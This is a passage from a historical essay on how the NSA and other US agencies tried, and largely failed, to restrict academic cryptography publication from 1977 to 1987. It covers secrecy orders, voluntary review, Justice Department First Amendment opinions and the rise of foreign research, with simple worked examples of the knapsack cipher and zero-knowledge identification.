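The division was awkward in practice because a telephone line might carry a defence contractor's plans one minute and a currency trade the next, so both agencies could claim responsibility for it. The NTIA soon also claimed a role in export policy for ciphers and the job of dealing with academics, and the NSA opposed both claims.

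This quarrel probably helped university researchers more than a favourable editorial did, because any new restriction on papers needed an administration willing to propose it, and one department wanted to promote what another wanted to restrict. Inman persuaded the rest of the Defense Department to support the NSA, and the dispute lasted all four years of Carter's term. Frank Press, the president's adviser on technology policy, was not ready to settle it until just before the 1980 election, so he left it to the Reagan administration.

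In Congress, Richardson Preyer, who chaired a House subcommittee on government information and individual rights, led hearings on the NSA's alleged interference in universities. His witnesses included David Kahn, who had publicised the suspicion that DES had a trap door, and George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, whose invention the government had tried to keep secret. Both men were known from the press, and their testimony made the hearings critical of the agency.

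But Preyer worked under Jack Brooks, who chaired the full Government Operations Committee and was the Commerce Department's most vocal supporter in its contest with the NSA. Brooks would have had reason to want such hearings even without the press coverage of Meyer, though the coverage gave him better witnesses.

Inman disliked the subcommittee's draft report and took it to Edward Boland, chairman of the House intelligence committee. Boland told Brooks to consult the intelligence committee before taking up such matters again. The criticism continued, but the NSA now had a powerful ally in the House. The hearings did not stop the agency from talking to academics, and they produced no law to protect academic papers. Johnson's account suggests something close to a stalemate, in which neither the NSA nor its critics could get Congress to settle the matter. This suited the researchers, because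 nothing clearly forbade them to publish.

### Secrecy orders in the news

Publicity was more likely to succeed against individual secrecy orders. Davida's university applied for a patent on his encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office warned him by letter that he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The Patent Office gave no reason for the order and did not say how long it would last or whether he could appeal.

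Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes how they tried to find out who was responsible. The Patent Office pointed them to the Army, but government files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the order came from the NSA. When their lawyers made no progress, the inventors took their story to Shapley at *Science* as a last resort. She published it on 8 September 1978, and the government lifted the order in October. It had already released Davida's invention in June, after protests and wide coverage.

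The scrambler is the clearest case in these years of the government retreating shortly after a news story, but the one-month gap is little proof that the story caused the retreat. After giving way to Davida, the government would have struggled to justify keeping a secrecy order on a cheap scrambler. It had also withdrawn its order on Feistel's cipher after only four weeks in 1973, before any of this publicity began. The NSA seems to have dropped such orders fairly easily when keeping them caused trouble, and by 1978 reporters could cause that trouble.

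Officials could drop an order quietly and lose one invention, but to pass the draft Act, the NSA needed votes and a president's support. It had neither, even before the argument over Meyer's letter became national news. Coverage of academic cryptography exposed this weakness and made the agency's remaining powers harder to use, but it did not cause the retreat from legislation. The journalism that hurt the NSA most was about domestic spying. Hersh and others had helped to create the political climate of 1977 with that reporting, at a time when Hellman was known mainly to other engineers.

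### The admiral at Berkeley

Inman believed from the start that a law would not be enough and that he would also have to talk to academics. Early in his time as director, he visited the University of California at Berkeley, where faculty had distrusted the government since the first years of the Vietnam War. Johnson quotes a description of the first hour as "a dialogue of the deaf". Then Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the problem if Inman was telling the truth and publication did endanger national security. According to Johnson, the group immediately began discussing compromises.

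Johnson's account comes from an interview with Norman Boardman, the NSA's former spokesman, and it flatters Inman, the agency's director. But the visit did produce an idea. The faculty wanted an "honest broker" whom both sides could trust, and Inman took this idea to Richard Atkinson, the NSF's director. Atkinson suggested the American Council on Education, an association of universities, and offered to pay if the council agreed to take part.

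In January 1979 Inman made the NSA's case in public at the annual meeting of the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. It was the first public speech by a director of the agency, and he called it "a significant break with NSA tradition and policy". He said that uncontrolled circulation of cryptologic information within the United States carried serious dangers. He argued that the government might occasionally have to restrict extremely sensitive technology, but conceded that in most cases it might have to allow free exchange. Speaking publicly at all was a defeat for G Group's position, because to explain why the agency cared about mathematics papers, he had to acknowledge that it sometimes broke foreign ciphers.

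The press's influence is easier to see in this speech. Johnson presents it as a response to the opening at Berkeley, but by 1979 other people's accounts of the dispute had also portrayed the NSA as the villain for more than a year. The NSA could not get a law or frighten tenured professors, so it had to persuade them, which it could hardly do while refusing to talk.

### Review without compulsion

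The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. At first they did not want to be bound by national security restrictions, but they accepted as a working hypothesis that some were needed. None of them sought a security clearance for the work, so they had to either accept the NSA's description of the danger largely on trust or reject it.

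They considered a compulsory system first. Authors would have had to send the NSA every paper on cryptography, as the agency defined it, before publication. The group rejected this, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was really necessary and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily if they had a choice. Wallerstein describes the procedure it recommended instead:

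- An author may send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
- The agency returns it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any changes, cuts or delays it wants.
- If the author disagrees, a committee of five can review the case. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
- The author and the journal may still ignore the result.

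A person who published without asking the committee, or against its advice, broke no rule, so the procedure was not prior restraint in the ordinary legal sense, although Johnson calls it that. This made it clearly different from the agency's other instruments.

| | Patent secrecy order | Draft Act | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covered | An invention in a patent application | Sensitive cryptologic material | Papers that authors chose to send |
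| How long it could delay publication | Not stated in Davida's case | Up to five years | As long as the author agreed |
| Penalty for publishing anyway | Two years in prison and $10,000 | Five years in prison and $10,000 | None |

Every member of the group except Davida accepted the plan. Hellman, whom Inman had lobbied privately, voted for it. Johnson says that Hellman and other academics had come to believe there was a legitimate national security interest in their work. The plan also left them free to publish, which must have made it easier to accept.

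Davida wrote a minority report against any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in actual cipher systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be the first step to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as evidence that the country needed controls. In June 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that an NSF advisory committee on mathematics and computing had also criticized the plan as a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's duty to support basic research.

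The early results did not bear this out. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and thought that two of them had implications for national security. It settled both cases to the authors' satisfaction. Johnson says the reviewers asked for very few changes and that authors made most of them easily. The agency also helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and Shamir thanked it.

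Some of that harmony came from the field's small size. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, mostly colleagues of one another, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so one competent agency could read everything that arrived. MIT was also already in the habit of sending its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. The 46 papers came from people willing to let the agency see their work, so they are weak evidence of what someone who refused to take part might have published.

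NSA officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through voluntary review and do serious damage. Researchers could submit a manuscript to a journal and the agency at the same time, which made this more likely because referees could be reading it before the agency had formed an opinion. A researcher with a result that important would also have had the strongest reasons to publish quickly, so voluntary review was least reliable for the papers the NSA most wanted to stop. Officials expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field.

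The arrangement lasted about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it eventually "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied so quickly.

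## 1978–1984: The Justice Department's doubts about licensing publication

While the NSA was seeking a new law, Justice Department lawyers were reviewing the existing rules. Joseph Meyer had warned the IEEE in 1977 that the ITAR covered papers on encryption. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the department whether the rules could lawfully do that. John Harmon headed the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions. On 11 May 1978, he told Press that the ITAR was unconstitutional where it required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their own ideas about cryptography.

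Harmon's advice is the best evidence that constitutional doubt protected academics, because it came from the government's own lawyers and his successors under President Reagan kept to it. But Harmon gave it seven months after Hellman spoke at Cornell, and he also described how the government could lawfully license papers.

### The objection to licences

*Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), an Office of Legal Counsel opinion for the State Department, sets out Harmon's reasoning. The reasoning starts from the ITAR's broad definition of an export, under which even a seminar talk could need a licence if a foreigner attended. Anyone who wilfully broke the rules risked two years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984).

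Harmon concluded that the rules covered much speech that the First Amendment protects. Because they required authors to get a licence from officials before publishing, they were also a prior restraint, which courts presume invalid unless the government can justify it. An official who refuses a licence silences the author without a trial, even if the refusal is a mistake.

One step in this argument was insecure because the Supreme Court had never directly decided how far the First Amendment protects scientific papers. Pierce relied on a remark in a 1973 obscenity case that listed scientific value alongside literary, artistic and political value. Courts had not clearly given technical material full protection, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981), an opinion on similar rules at the Commerce Department, makes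 the more cautious point that they had never given it less.

Harmon did not think the government had to leave cryptography papers alone. He advised that it might be able to go on licensing the same range of disclosures if it made two changes:

- It would need precise standards for granting and refusing licences, to prevent arbitrary or inconsistent decisions. The existing rules let the State Department refuse whenever it thought that refusal would serve world peace, national security or foreign policy.
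- It would have to seek prompt court review whenever it refused permission. Under the existing rules, the department could refuse without going to court, and an author who objected would have had to start any lawsuit.

*Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's short introduction to the memorandum, describes the restrictions as a prior restraint without meaningful safeguards.

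The second change resembles what the Supreme Court demanded of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). According to Pierce's summary, the censor must either grant a licence promptly or go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film. Any ban before the judgment must be as short as possible. If the same rules had applied to ciphers, the government would have had to persuade a judge quickly that a particular paper was dangerous, and could not have held it up simply by delaying its answer.

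### Edler's contract with a French firm

The leading case on the ITAR and free speech, *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), did not involve ciphers. Edler, an American aerospace firm, agreed to give a French company technical help with tape wrapping, which Pierce describes as missile and rocket technology. The State Department refused a licence, but Edler passed on some of the information while its application was pending and some after the refusal. The government prosecuted the firm, which argued that the information was protected speech. The trial court rejected this argument and convicted it.

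The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a new trial but left the ITAR in place, interpreting the rules narrowly. Technical data needed a licence only if it was significantly and directly related to specific articles on the munitions list. If the information had both peaceful and military uses, the exporter also had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The judges thought that, with those limits, the rules controlled the conduct of helping a foreign enterprise get military equipment and did not interfere with protected speech.

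Academics could take some comfort from this ruling, because the judges worried that a broad reading of the ITAR "could seriously impede scientific research and publishing". But they rejected Edler's complaint about the licensing procedure, because the firm could have asked for a review inside the State Department and then gone to court itself. So an appeals court had seen no need for the kind of review Harmon wanted. Pierce argues that the judges misread *Freedman*, which requires the government to go to court, and this seems right. Still, an official who wanted to keep licensing papers could cite the decision.

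In August 1978 one of Harmon's deputies wrote to the White House science office that the *Edler* ruling helped answer the Justice Department's objections for blueprints and similar data, but did not settle them for cryptographic ideas.

### A contract, a brochure and a conference paper

In December 1980 the State Department proposed a revision of the ITAR that was meant to reduce the number of disclosures needing a licence, but did not adopt Harmon's court review. The department asked the Justice Department whether the revision went far enough. Theodore Olson, Harmon's successor, replied on 1 July 1981 with an opinion that sorted exporters by their connection to the foreigner who received the information.

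| What the exporter does | Example | Can the government require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a foreign firm under a contract or similar arrangement | A consultant improves a Swiss company's cipher machine | Yes |
| Promotes a sale | A brochure gives design details of a voice scrambler | Probably |
| Speaks or publishes with mere reason to know that foreigners may use the data | A professor presents a paper on a new cipher | Generally no |

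The consultant is in the same position as Edler. Olson compared technical advice under such a contract to information that one bank robber gives another, which the First Amendment does not protect because it is part of the crime. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, since a foreign company breaks no American law by making arms in its own country. But he thought the government had a compelling interest in stopping Americans from helping and could not control the foreign company directly.

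Olson suggested in a footnote that the *Edler* rule might be too generous to exporters, because a foreign firm with no present plan to make arms could change its mind once it had the ability. This hardly mattered for cryptography, because the munitions list included speech scramblers and privacy devices. A Swiss company making cipher machines for banks was already making a listed item.

The brochure is commercial speech, roughly speech that proposes a sale. Courts give it less protection than other speech, and the Office of Legal Counsel thought they would probably uphold a licence requirement for four reasons. The government had a significant interest in keeping military technology from other countries. The American public would lose little if technical data arrived late. The law protects commercial speech largely for the benefit of customers, and foreign arms makers generally have no constitutional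 right to receive information from Americans. Finally, courts tend to defer to the government on military matters.

Charging money does not by itself turn information into commercial speech, so a professor could sell a textbook on ciphers without losing full protection. But a conference talk could be a sales pitch. The FBI had told Olson's office that people sometimes used international meetings to promote sensitive technology. A company engineer showing a new scrambler to possible foreign buyers might therefore need a licence, while a professor presenting the same mathematics would not.

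Olson's examples of protected speakers were a university lecturer and an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends. Both might have reason to know that a listener could take the information abroad, where somebody could use it to make arms. He thought this was not enough to remove their protection, because neither speaker had joined in what the foreigner might do. He relied on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected speech unless it was both meant to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. A lecture that a stranger might later use to do harm falls well short of that standard.

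Olson allowed an exception for disclosures that posed a grave and immediate threat, such as giving an adversary important military information for current use against the United States. He also left open whether the government could license data that had only military uses. Neither exception would have covered much academic cryptography. A paper showing how to read a cipher that American forces were then using might have qualified, but most papers concerned general methods. Banks were already using DES, and commercial demand may have helped researchers by making it hard to argue that new ciphers had only military uses.

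Under this approach, the same algorithm might need a licence in a consultancy contract but not in a conference paper. The government's legal authority was firm over companies but weak over professors. Even its control over companies was incomplete, because foreign manufacturers could read published papers.

### What the new rules exempted

The State Department tried again in June 1984. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), dated 5 July, examines that draft. It would have let Americans share several kinds of information with foreigners without a licence:

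- Published information that anyone could get from bookshops, newsstands, subscriptions or public libraries.
- General mathematical and engineering information that was only indirectly useful for defence.
- Unclassified data that a university or company disclosed in the United States to its own full-time foreign employees. They had to live permanently in the country, could not come from a prohibited state such as the Soviet Union, and had to receive written notice not to pass the data on to other foreigners.

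There were also narrower exemptions for American companies' American staff abroad and for some exports to Canada.

Both the 1980 draft and the rules in force in 1983 exempted published information, so its exclusion in the 1984 draft was not new, although it looks like the main victory for academics. The 1984 draft no longer counted such information as technical data at all, but the Justice lawyers thought this made no practical difference. They added in a footnote that once information was public, they could not conceive of a constitutional way to restrict its export.

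The 1984 draft still restricted unpublished work. The 1980 draft had usually counted a conversation inside the United States as an export only if the speaker knew, or had reason to know, that the information would leave the country. The 1984 draft dropped that condition and covered any disclosure to a foreign person unless an exemption applied. A professor could have discussed an unfinished paper on a cipher device with a French colleague employed full-time at her university, but she would have needed written permission to discuss it with a French student, seminar visitor or friend. On its face, the draft would also have prevented her from sending the manuscript to a referee in Paris.

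Larry Simms, who signed the July opinion, objected that requiring written permission was no different from requiring a licence. Courts had limited convictions under the export law to people who knew they were breaking it, and he thought this might narrow the rules in practice. But he was not sure it would narrow them enough, and he again advised the State Department to narrow them itself.

The Justice Department's lawyers were still objecting in August. In *S. 979, Amendments to the Export Administration Act*, Olson (1984) noted that the Senate had passed definitions much like those his office had criticised in the Commerce Department's rules. He proposed warning the members of Congress who were settling the final text. In a later court brief on encryption software, the U.S. government (1996) claimed that it had amended the ITAR since *Edler* to add further exceptions protecting speech. It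 was defending the rules, so it had a strong incentive to stress the improvements.

### Who knew about the 1978 memorandum

For nearly two years hardly any researcher could have relied on Harmon's memorandum, because neither Press nor the Justice Department published it. Press treated it as confidential advice for a decision not yet made. In February 1980, Justice Department witnesses answered questions about it before Richardson Preyer's House subcommittee, which then declared it a public document and printed it with the record of its hearings.

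The NSA had the memorandum much earlier. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) complains that the outside members of the Public Cryptography Study Group, who were then negotiating with the agency over voluntary review, still had no copies in mid-September 1980. Other parties to the talks had had the memorandum for more than two years, which implies that the NSA had it in 1978. Pierce writes that the agency told the group about the memorandum during its meetings. Both accounts can be true if members heard about it before they received the text.

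It is less clear when the State Department first saw the memorandum. The department almost certainly knew about the hearings in early 1980, and Olson summarised the memorandum for its licensing office in July 1981.

The memorandum came too late to help Hellman decide to speak in October 1977, or to explain why the government did not prosecute him in the following seven months. Researchers who published in 1978 and 1979 did not know that the Justice Department partly agreed with them.

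Academic cryptographers may still have benefited from the Justice Department's doubts. The department would have had to bring any prosecution, and its own lawyers had written that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. From 1980, a defence lawyer could have quoted them in court. That must have made a test case unattractive, even though the advice was not binding and the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with it.

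Bobby Inman's public statements as NSA director suggest that he knew his legal position was weak. He told *Science* in October 1978 that the government could classify private research only in the special cases covered by the patent and export laws. In a January 1979 speech, quoted at length by the House committee, he said he knew of "no limitations whatsoever" on publishing private cryptologic research in the United States or on exporting the publications. By then the agency had almost certainly read Harmon's memorandum, but neither statement shows that the memorandum had changed Inman's mind.

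### Claims that outlived the advice

The State Department still claimed some authority over academics. In February 1980, the same month that the Justice witnesses appeared at the House hearing, its Office of Munitions Control published a newsletter to calm fears about the ITAR. The office explained that basic theory, general mathematics and publication within the United States needed no licence. But Americans still needed approval to disclose cryptologic technical data to foreigners in academic presentations or even informal discussions. The office counted algorithms with an advanced cryptologic use as technical data, so a cipher like RSA would presumably have qualified.

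As a result, a cryptographer could publish a new algorithm in an American journal that foreigners could read without asking anyone, but needed permission to describe it to a foreign colleague before publication. The State Department had given up the part of its claim that mattered most to the spread of ideas and kept a part that was hard to enforce. The House committee thought the newsletter clarified little and called the export rules "a vague but constant threat" to public cryptography.

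Pierce goes further and says that the NSA told the study group in 1980 that the ITAR authorised prior restraint on cryptography papers. But in the passage he quotes as support, Inman said only that an ambiguity in the rules "could be viewed as" requiring review before domestic publication, and that the agency was trying to have it clarified. The NSA did want compulsory review, but it seems to have stopped claiming that existing law gave it that power.

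The export rules could still frighten scientists in other fields. In August 1982, according to Pierce, officials from the State, Commerce and Defense departments used the threat of ITAR penalties to force more than a hundred unclassified papers out of an international symposium on optical engineering in San Diego. This was four years after Harmon's memorandum and a year after Olson's opinion. The First Amendment protects papers on optics as much as papers on cryptography, so constitutional doubt alone cannot explain why cryptographers could speak. Cryptographers had also already defied one threat, a university had offered to defend one of them, and the NSA had agreed to a voluntary system.

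No court seems to have ruled on a cryptography paper in these years. In December 1980 the House committee described this whole area of law, from secrecy orders to export controls, as almost untested under the Constitution. Pierce's 1984 discussion of technical-data cases includes Edler's missile technology and an armoured car in Portugal, but no cryptographer's paper. Judge Patel ruled only in 1996, in Daniel Bernstein's case, that licensing speech about encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint.

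A court in the early 1980s might have ruled for the government. In 1973, the judge in the armoured car case had held that the government could forbid people to give foreign governments technical data about weapons. Pierce, who thought the ITAR unconstitutional as applied to cryptography papers, also believed that the Supreme Court had become more willing to accept national security as a reason for restricting speech. But his examples included a former CIA employee and soldiers on a military base, who had ties to the government that a university mathematician lacked.

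### A lawful scheme that nobody built

The Constitution may not have decided the outcome. The best reason for doubt is that Harmon had told the government how it might fix the rules and keep licensing cryptographic disclosures. Courts would also sometimes stop publication, as a federal judge did in 1979 with an article on nuclear weapons in *The Progressive*.

Inman described a similar scheme in his January 1979 speech. He said that any restriction on domestic publication should apply only to a central core of critical information, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. The government should carry the burden of proof, get approval from a court, perhaps a special one that could protect secrets, and compensate people who lost money. These safeguards went beyond Harmon's two conditions. Pierce also ended his article by proposing a law for limited review before publication, which he thought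 would satisfy the First Amendment.

Later in July 1981, in its opinion on the Commerce Department's rules, Olson's office suggested that the government could drop licences and instead punish people after they exported technical data knowing or intending that it would probably harm national security. Authors could ask for advice first but would not have to. The Office of Legal Counsel thought such a law could cover far more conduct than a licensing system. The voluntary review of the 1980s let authors ask for advice in much the same way, but nobody could punish them for ignoring it.

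Neither route suited the NSA well. To stop a paper in court, the agency would have had to explain why the paper was dangerous, and doing so could reveal which ciphers it could read or which American systems were weak. A special court would have reduced this risk but not removed it. Punishment after publication would have come too late, because foreign governments would already have the paper. Pierce adds that a criminal trial might expose information more harmful than the original disclosure.

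The agency would also have needed help from Congress to do this securely. The Justice lawyers had advised in 1981 that clear legislative authority for the technical data rules would be useful, but Congress had shown no interest in the NSA's draft Act. The State Department could have adopted Harmon's two conditions in its own regulations without a new law, but its 1980 draft contained no promise to go to court.

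## 1981–1987: Cryptography research spreads abroad

Even a licensing scheme that satisfied the Justice Department would have bound only people within reach of American law, so a mathematician in Israel or Sweden could have ignored it. How much this protected American researchers depends on how many mathematicians abroad worked on cryptography, how good their work was and when they began to publish it.

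In mid-1981 foreign researchers were still a minority. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, reported dozens of papers over the previous five years, "mostly by Americans but also by foreign nationals". They worked at the research institute SRI International and wrote for the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that had been competing with the NSA for control of the field. A warning that foreigners were catching up would have suited the NTIA, so their statement that Americans still wrote most of the papers is credible.

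### Santa Barbara, Burg Feuerstein and Udine

In the 1970s cryptographers mostly presented their work at broader meetings, such as the symposium at Cornell. The first CRYPTO conference took place in Santa Barbara, California, on 24–26 August 1981, according to the entry *1st CRYPTO 1981* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The programme in IACR's *Crypto 81 proceedings* lists the speakers' institutions, which allows a count by country. The conference also had a rump session for short, informal talks.

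| Where the speakers worked | Main sessions | Rump session | All talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Britain | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Israel | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sweden | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| West Germany | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 43 |

Speakers from abroad gave 22 per cent of the talks in the main sessions and 30 per cent overall. Travel to California was expensive, so researchers abroad probably did a somewhat larger share of the world's research than these figures suggest.

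Two NSA officials also took part in the cryptographers' own conference. Larry Hatch described an agency programme in a session partly about funding, and Melville Klein joined a panel on how to divide responsibility between national and commercial security.

A European workshop followed seven months later at Burg Feuerstein in West Germany, from 29 March to 2 April 1982. Dagstuhl's *System Security*, a page about a later seminar, calls it the first open research meeting on cryptography in Europe. The preface to its proceedings, *Cryptography*, edited by Thomas Beth, reports 76 participants from 14 nations. It also notes that the castle is a fake, built in the early 1940s to hide a communications engineering centre that did cryptographic research.

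Some people attended both meetings. dblp's *Cryptography Workshop (EUROCRYPT) 1982* lists papers by Henry Beker, an Englishman who had spoken at Santa Barbara, and by Konheim, Feistel's former manager at IBM, who had moved to the university in Santa Barbara.

So many meetings in so short a time needed coordination. According to *Accounts of IACR Formation*, a set of reprinted reports, David Chaum proposed an international body in his opening remarks at CRYPTO '82, which he organised in Santa Barbara that August. Attendees nominated a seven-member planning committee, which met at the end of the conference and chose the working title International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). The association would coordinate conferences and publish a bulletin. Six of the committee's members worked in the United States, and the seventh was Beker. The new association helped sponsor the next European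 meeting, in Udine, Italy, in March 1983. The meeting's organisers came from England and West Germany.

### An Israeli breaks a Stanford cipher

A paper at CRYPTO '82 suggests that some foreign speakers' results could replace American ones, which matters more than how many foreign speakers there were. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA who had left MIT for the Weizmann Institute in Israel, presented a fast way to break the basic version of a public-key cipher that Merkle and Hellman had invented at Stanford.

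In a small example of their cipher, Bob starts with a secret list in which each number is larger than the sum of those before it: 2, 3, 7, 14. He multiplies each number by 10 and divides by 31. The remainders, 20, 30, 8 and 16, are his public key.

- Alice wants to send the bits 1011. She adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends 44.
- Bob multiplies 44 by 28, which undoes the multiplication by 10, because 10 × 28 = 280 leaves 1 when divided by 31. He gets 1,232, which leaves 23.
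- He now works down his secret list. The sum must include 14, because the other three numbers add up to only 12. That leaves 9, which must include 7, and then 2. He has recovered 1011.

An eavesdropper has to find which public numbers add up to 44. This is trivial with four numbers, but with a hundred there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try. Shamir showed that the eavesdropper does not need Bob's own 10 and 31, because other pairs of numbers also turn the public list into an easy one. Shamir's method found such a pair efficiently.

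The American researchers Ernest Brickell, James Davis and Gustavus Simmons presented a preliminary report on breaking this family of ciphers at the same conference, according to rankdblp, a listing of conference papers. Brickell and Simmons worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Even if the government had held their report back, everyone at the conference could still have learned from Shamir that the basic cipher was unsafe.

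Foreign researchers also contributed new constructions and analysis. At CRYPTO 81, Shamir described a way to generate random-looking numbers in which predicting the next number is as hard as breaking RSA. In the rump session, Shimon Even of the Technion in Israel spoke on signing contracts at a distance. The following year, he published a protocol with Oded Goldreich and Abraham Lempel that lets two people who distrust each other exchange signatures gradually, so that neither is bound much sooner than the other. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory analysed regularities in DES.

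### What a national rule costs

Scientists get credit for publishing a result first. If a government delays a paper while researchers elsewhere are working on the same problem, the result comes out anyway and those researchers get the credit. Britain had already lost credit for public-key cryptography this way. GCHQ kept Ellis's and Cocks's papers secret, so the methods have American names.

Walling and colleagues wrote that the export and invention secrecy laws limited the patent rights of American inventors but not of foreign ones. They expected the United States to lose some technological leadership if it kept its existing policies. They recommended controlling technical data only when it would transfer manufacturing know-how significantly better than what was available abroad, and they advised against using the ITAR to restrict scientific talks or publications. The following year, according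 to the National Research Council, a National Academy of Sciences review concluded more broadly that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken the country's technology enough to harm its security.

These arguments depend on other governments leaving their own researchers alone. According to Walling and colleagues, Britain did require users to register their keys with the government before encrypting anything on the national telephone network. But that rule covered the use of ciphers, and British researchers could still speak in Santa Barbara about designing them. To keep new results secret after 1982, Washington would have needed publication restrictions in Israel and most of the countries represented at Burg Feuerstein, and the NSA had failed to get such restrictions from its own Congress.

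### Proving identity without revealing the secret

In 1987 the American government tried to suppress a foreign research result. Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige, had invented a way for people to prove who they were without revealing anything a thief could reuse. Landau explains in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that a password or PIN proves identity by revealing a fixed secret, which an eavesdropper or a dishonest shopkeeper can copy.

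The new method relies on the difficulty of undoing a squaring when one keeps only remainders. Everybody uses the same public number, the product of two large primes that nobody else knows. In a simplified version with the number 77, Alice has the secret 10. Its square is 100, which leaves 23 when divided by 77, and she publishes the 23. To prove to a shop that she knows the secret:

1. She picks a random number, 15, and sends the remainder of its square, 71.
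2. The shop replies with 0 or 1, chosen at random.
3. If it sent 0, she reveals the 15, and the shop checks that its square leaves 71. If it sent 1, she sends 15 × 10 = 150, which leaves 73. The shop squares 73, which leaves 16, and checks that 71 × 23 = 1,633 also leaves 16.

An impostor can prepare a first number that lets him answer a challenge of 0, or one that lets him answer a challenge of 1. He can't prepare one that works for both, because he could then divide one answer by the other to get a working secret. He therefore fails each round half the time, and his chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The shop learns nothing useful about the secret, 10, because in each round it sees either a random number or the secret multiplied by a random number.

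The published scheme uses several secrets at once to reduce the number of rounds. Landau says it was about a hundred times faster than schemes based on RSA, which made it practical for a plastic card with a small chip.

### The secrecy order of January 1987

The three Israelis applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986. Their application mentioned potential military uses, so the Patent Office had to send it to the defence agencies. The Army asked for a secrecy order, and the Patent Office, which had no power to refuse, issued one on 6 January 1987, three days before the six-month deadline. The order required the inventors to warn every American they had told about the work and to report every foreigner they had told. The penalties for disobeying were the same as in Davida's order.

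They could not realistically have complied. In the summer of 1986 they had lectured at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States. They had also presented the method at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley and, a week later, at CRYPTO 86. The Weizmann Institute was mailing copies of a paper to people who asked for it, and one reached Toronto with a covering letter dated 20 August 1986. In a message to an online discussion group, *Closing the Barn Door, American Style*, Outerbridge (1987) told others who had sent for the paper to "keep it secret!" and then offered it to everyone else as a future collector's item.

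Outerbridge's message reproduces an Associated Press story of 25 February 1987 in which Shamir said he was surprised to get the letter because he was "born in Israel, raised in Israel and educated in Israel". Israeli money had also funded the work. Shamir blamed a bureaucratic mistake, which is easy to believe given the volume of applications. A Patent Office lawyer told the AP that about 6,000 of the previous year's 125,000 applications had gone to the Defense Department for review.

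Shamir was due to present a paper in New York that May. He wrote to the conference's programme committee, explained that the order required it to destroy its copies, and asked what to do. The committee told colleagues. Scientists at Bell Laboratories made calls, and a New York Times reporter prepared a front-page story about the case. Several computer scientists and the reporter rang the NSA, whose cryptologists knew that the work was Israeli and already public. No one had told the agency about the order before the Patent Office issued it. The government rescinded the order within two days, although Shamir did not receive official word for another month and a half.

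The NSA refused to comment, so the only evidence of its role is the timing and the beliefs of the people involved. Shamir was convinced that the agency had helped, and on 26 May he told an audience of about 300 that "the NSA guys" had been "extremely helpful behind the scenes". Landau thinks the government would probably have dropped the order anyway. The agency had a reason to help, since researchers had by then sent it more than 500 papers for voluntary review and might have stopped if the government had punished one of the field's best-known members. The reporter called at the same time as the scientists, so it is impossible to tell how much the threat of publicity mattered.

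The official reason for lifting the secrecy order was that the inventors were not American citizens. Defense Department spokesmen said the Army would not have requested the order if its evaluators had known this or known that the work was already public. The US government could threaten the Israeli inventors with little more than the loss of an American patent and prosecution if they visited the United States.

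### Foreign readers and foreign authors

Foreign research cannot have been a main cause of the NSA's retreat between 1977 and 1980. Hellman's talk, the failure of the draft Act and the start of negotiations over voluntary review all came before 1981. The first CRYPTO conference, Burg Feuerstein and the IACR came later.

In 1977 academic cryptography had many foreign readers but few foreign authors. Diffie and Hellman had presented parts of their work in Sweden in 1976, and libraries abroad held the journals. The NSA wanted to restrict papers because of these foreign readers, but restriction is futile when foreign authors can publish the same results themselves. Shamir, an Israeli, was subject to American law when he helped invent RSA because he was working in Massachusetts, but by August 1981 he was back in Israel.

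Research abroad better explains why the government did not try again to license cryptography papers. Any new restriction would have handicapped Americans in a field where Israelis were already breaking Stanford's ciphers. But the Justice Department's advice and the voluntary review, both in place before most of the growth in foreign research, probably also helped. Foreign competition did not always restrain officials, either. They forced papers out of the San Diego optics symposium in the same month as Shamir's talk at CRYPTO '82, although optics was also an international science.

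The order on Shamir's patent is the only case here in which the government cited foreign authorship as its reason for backing down. It had also backed down in 1978, when it lifted the order on Davida, who worked in Wisconsin, and called the affair a "bureaucratic snafu".

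## 1978–1987: The NSA concentrates on exports, standards and funding

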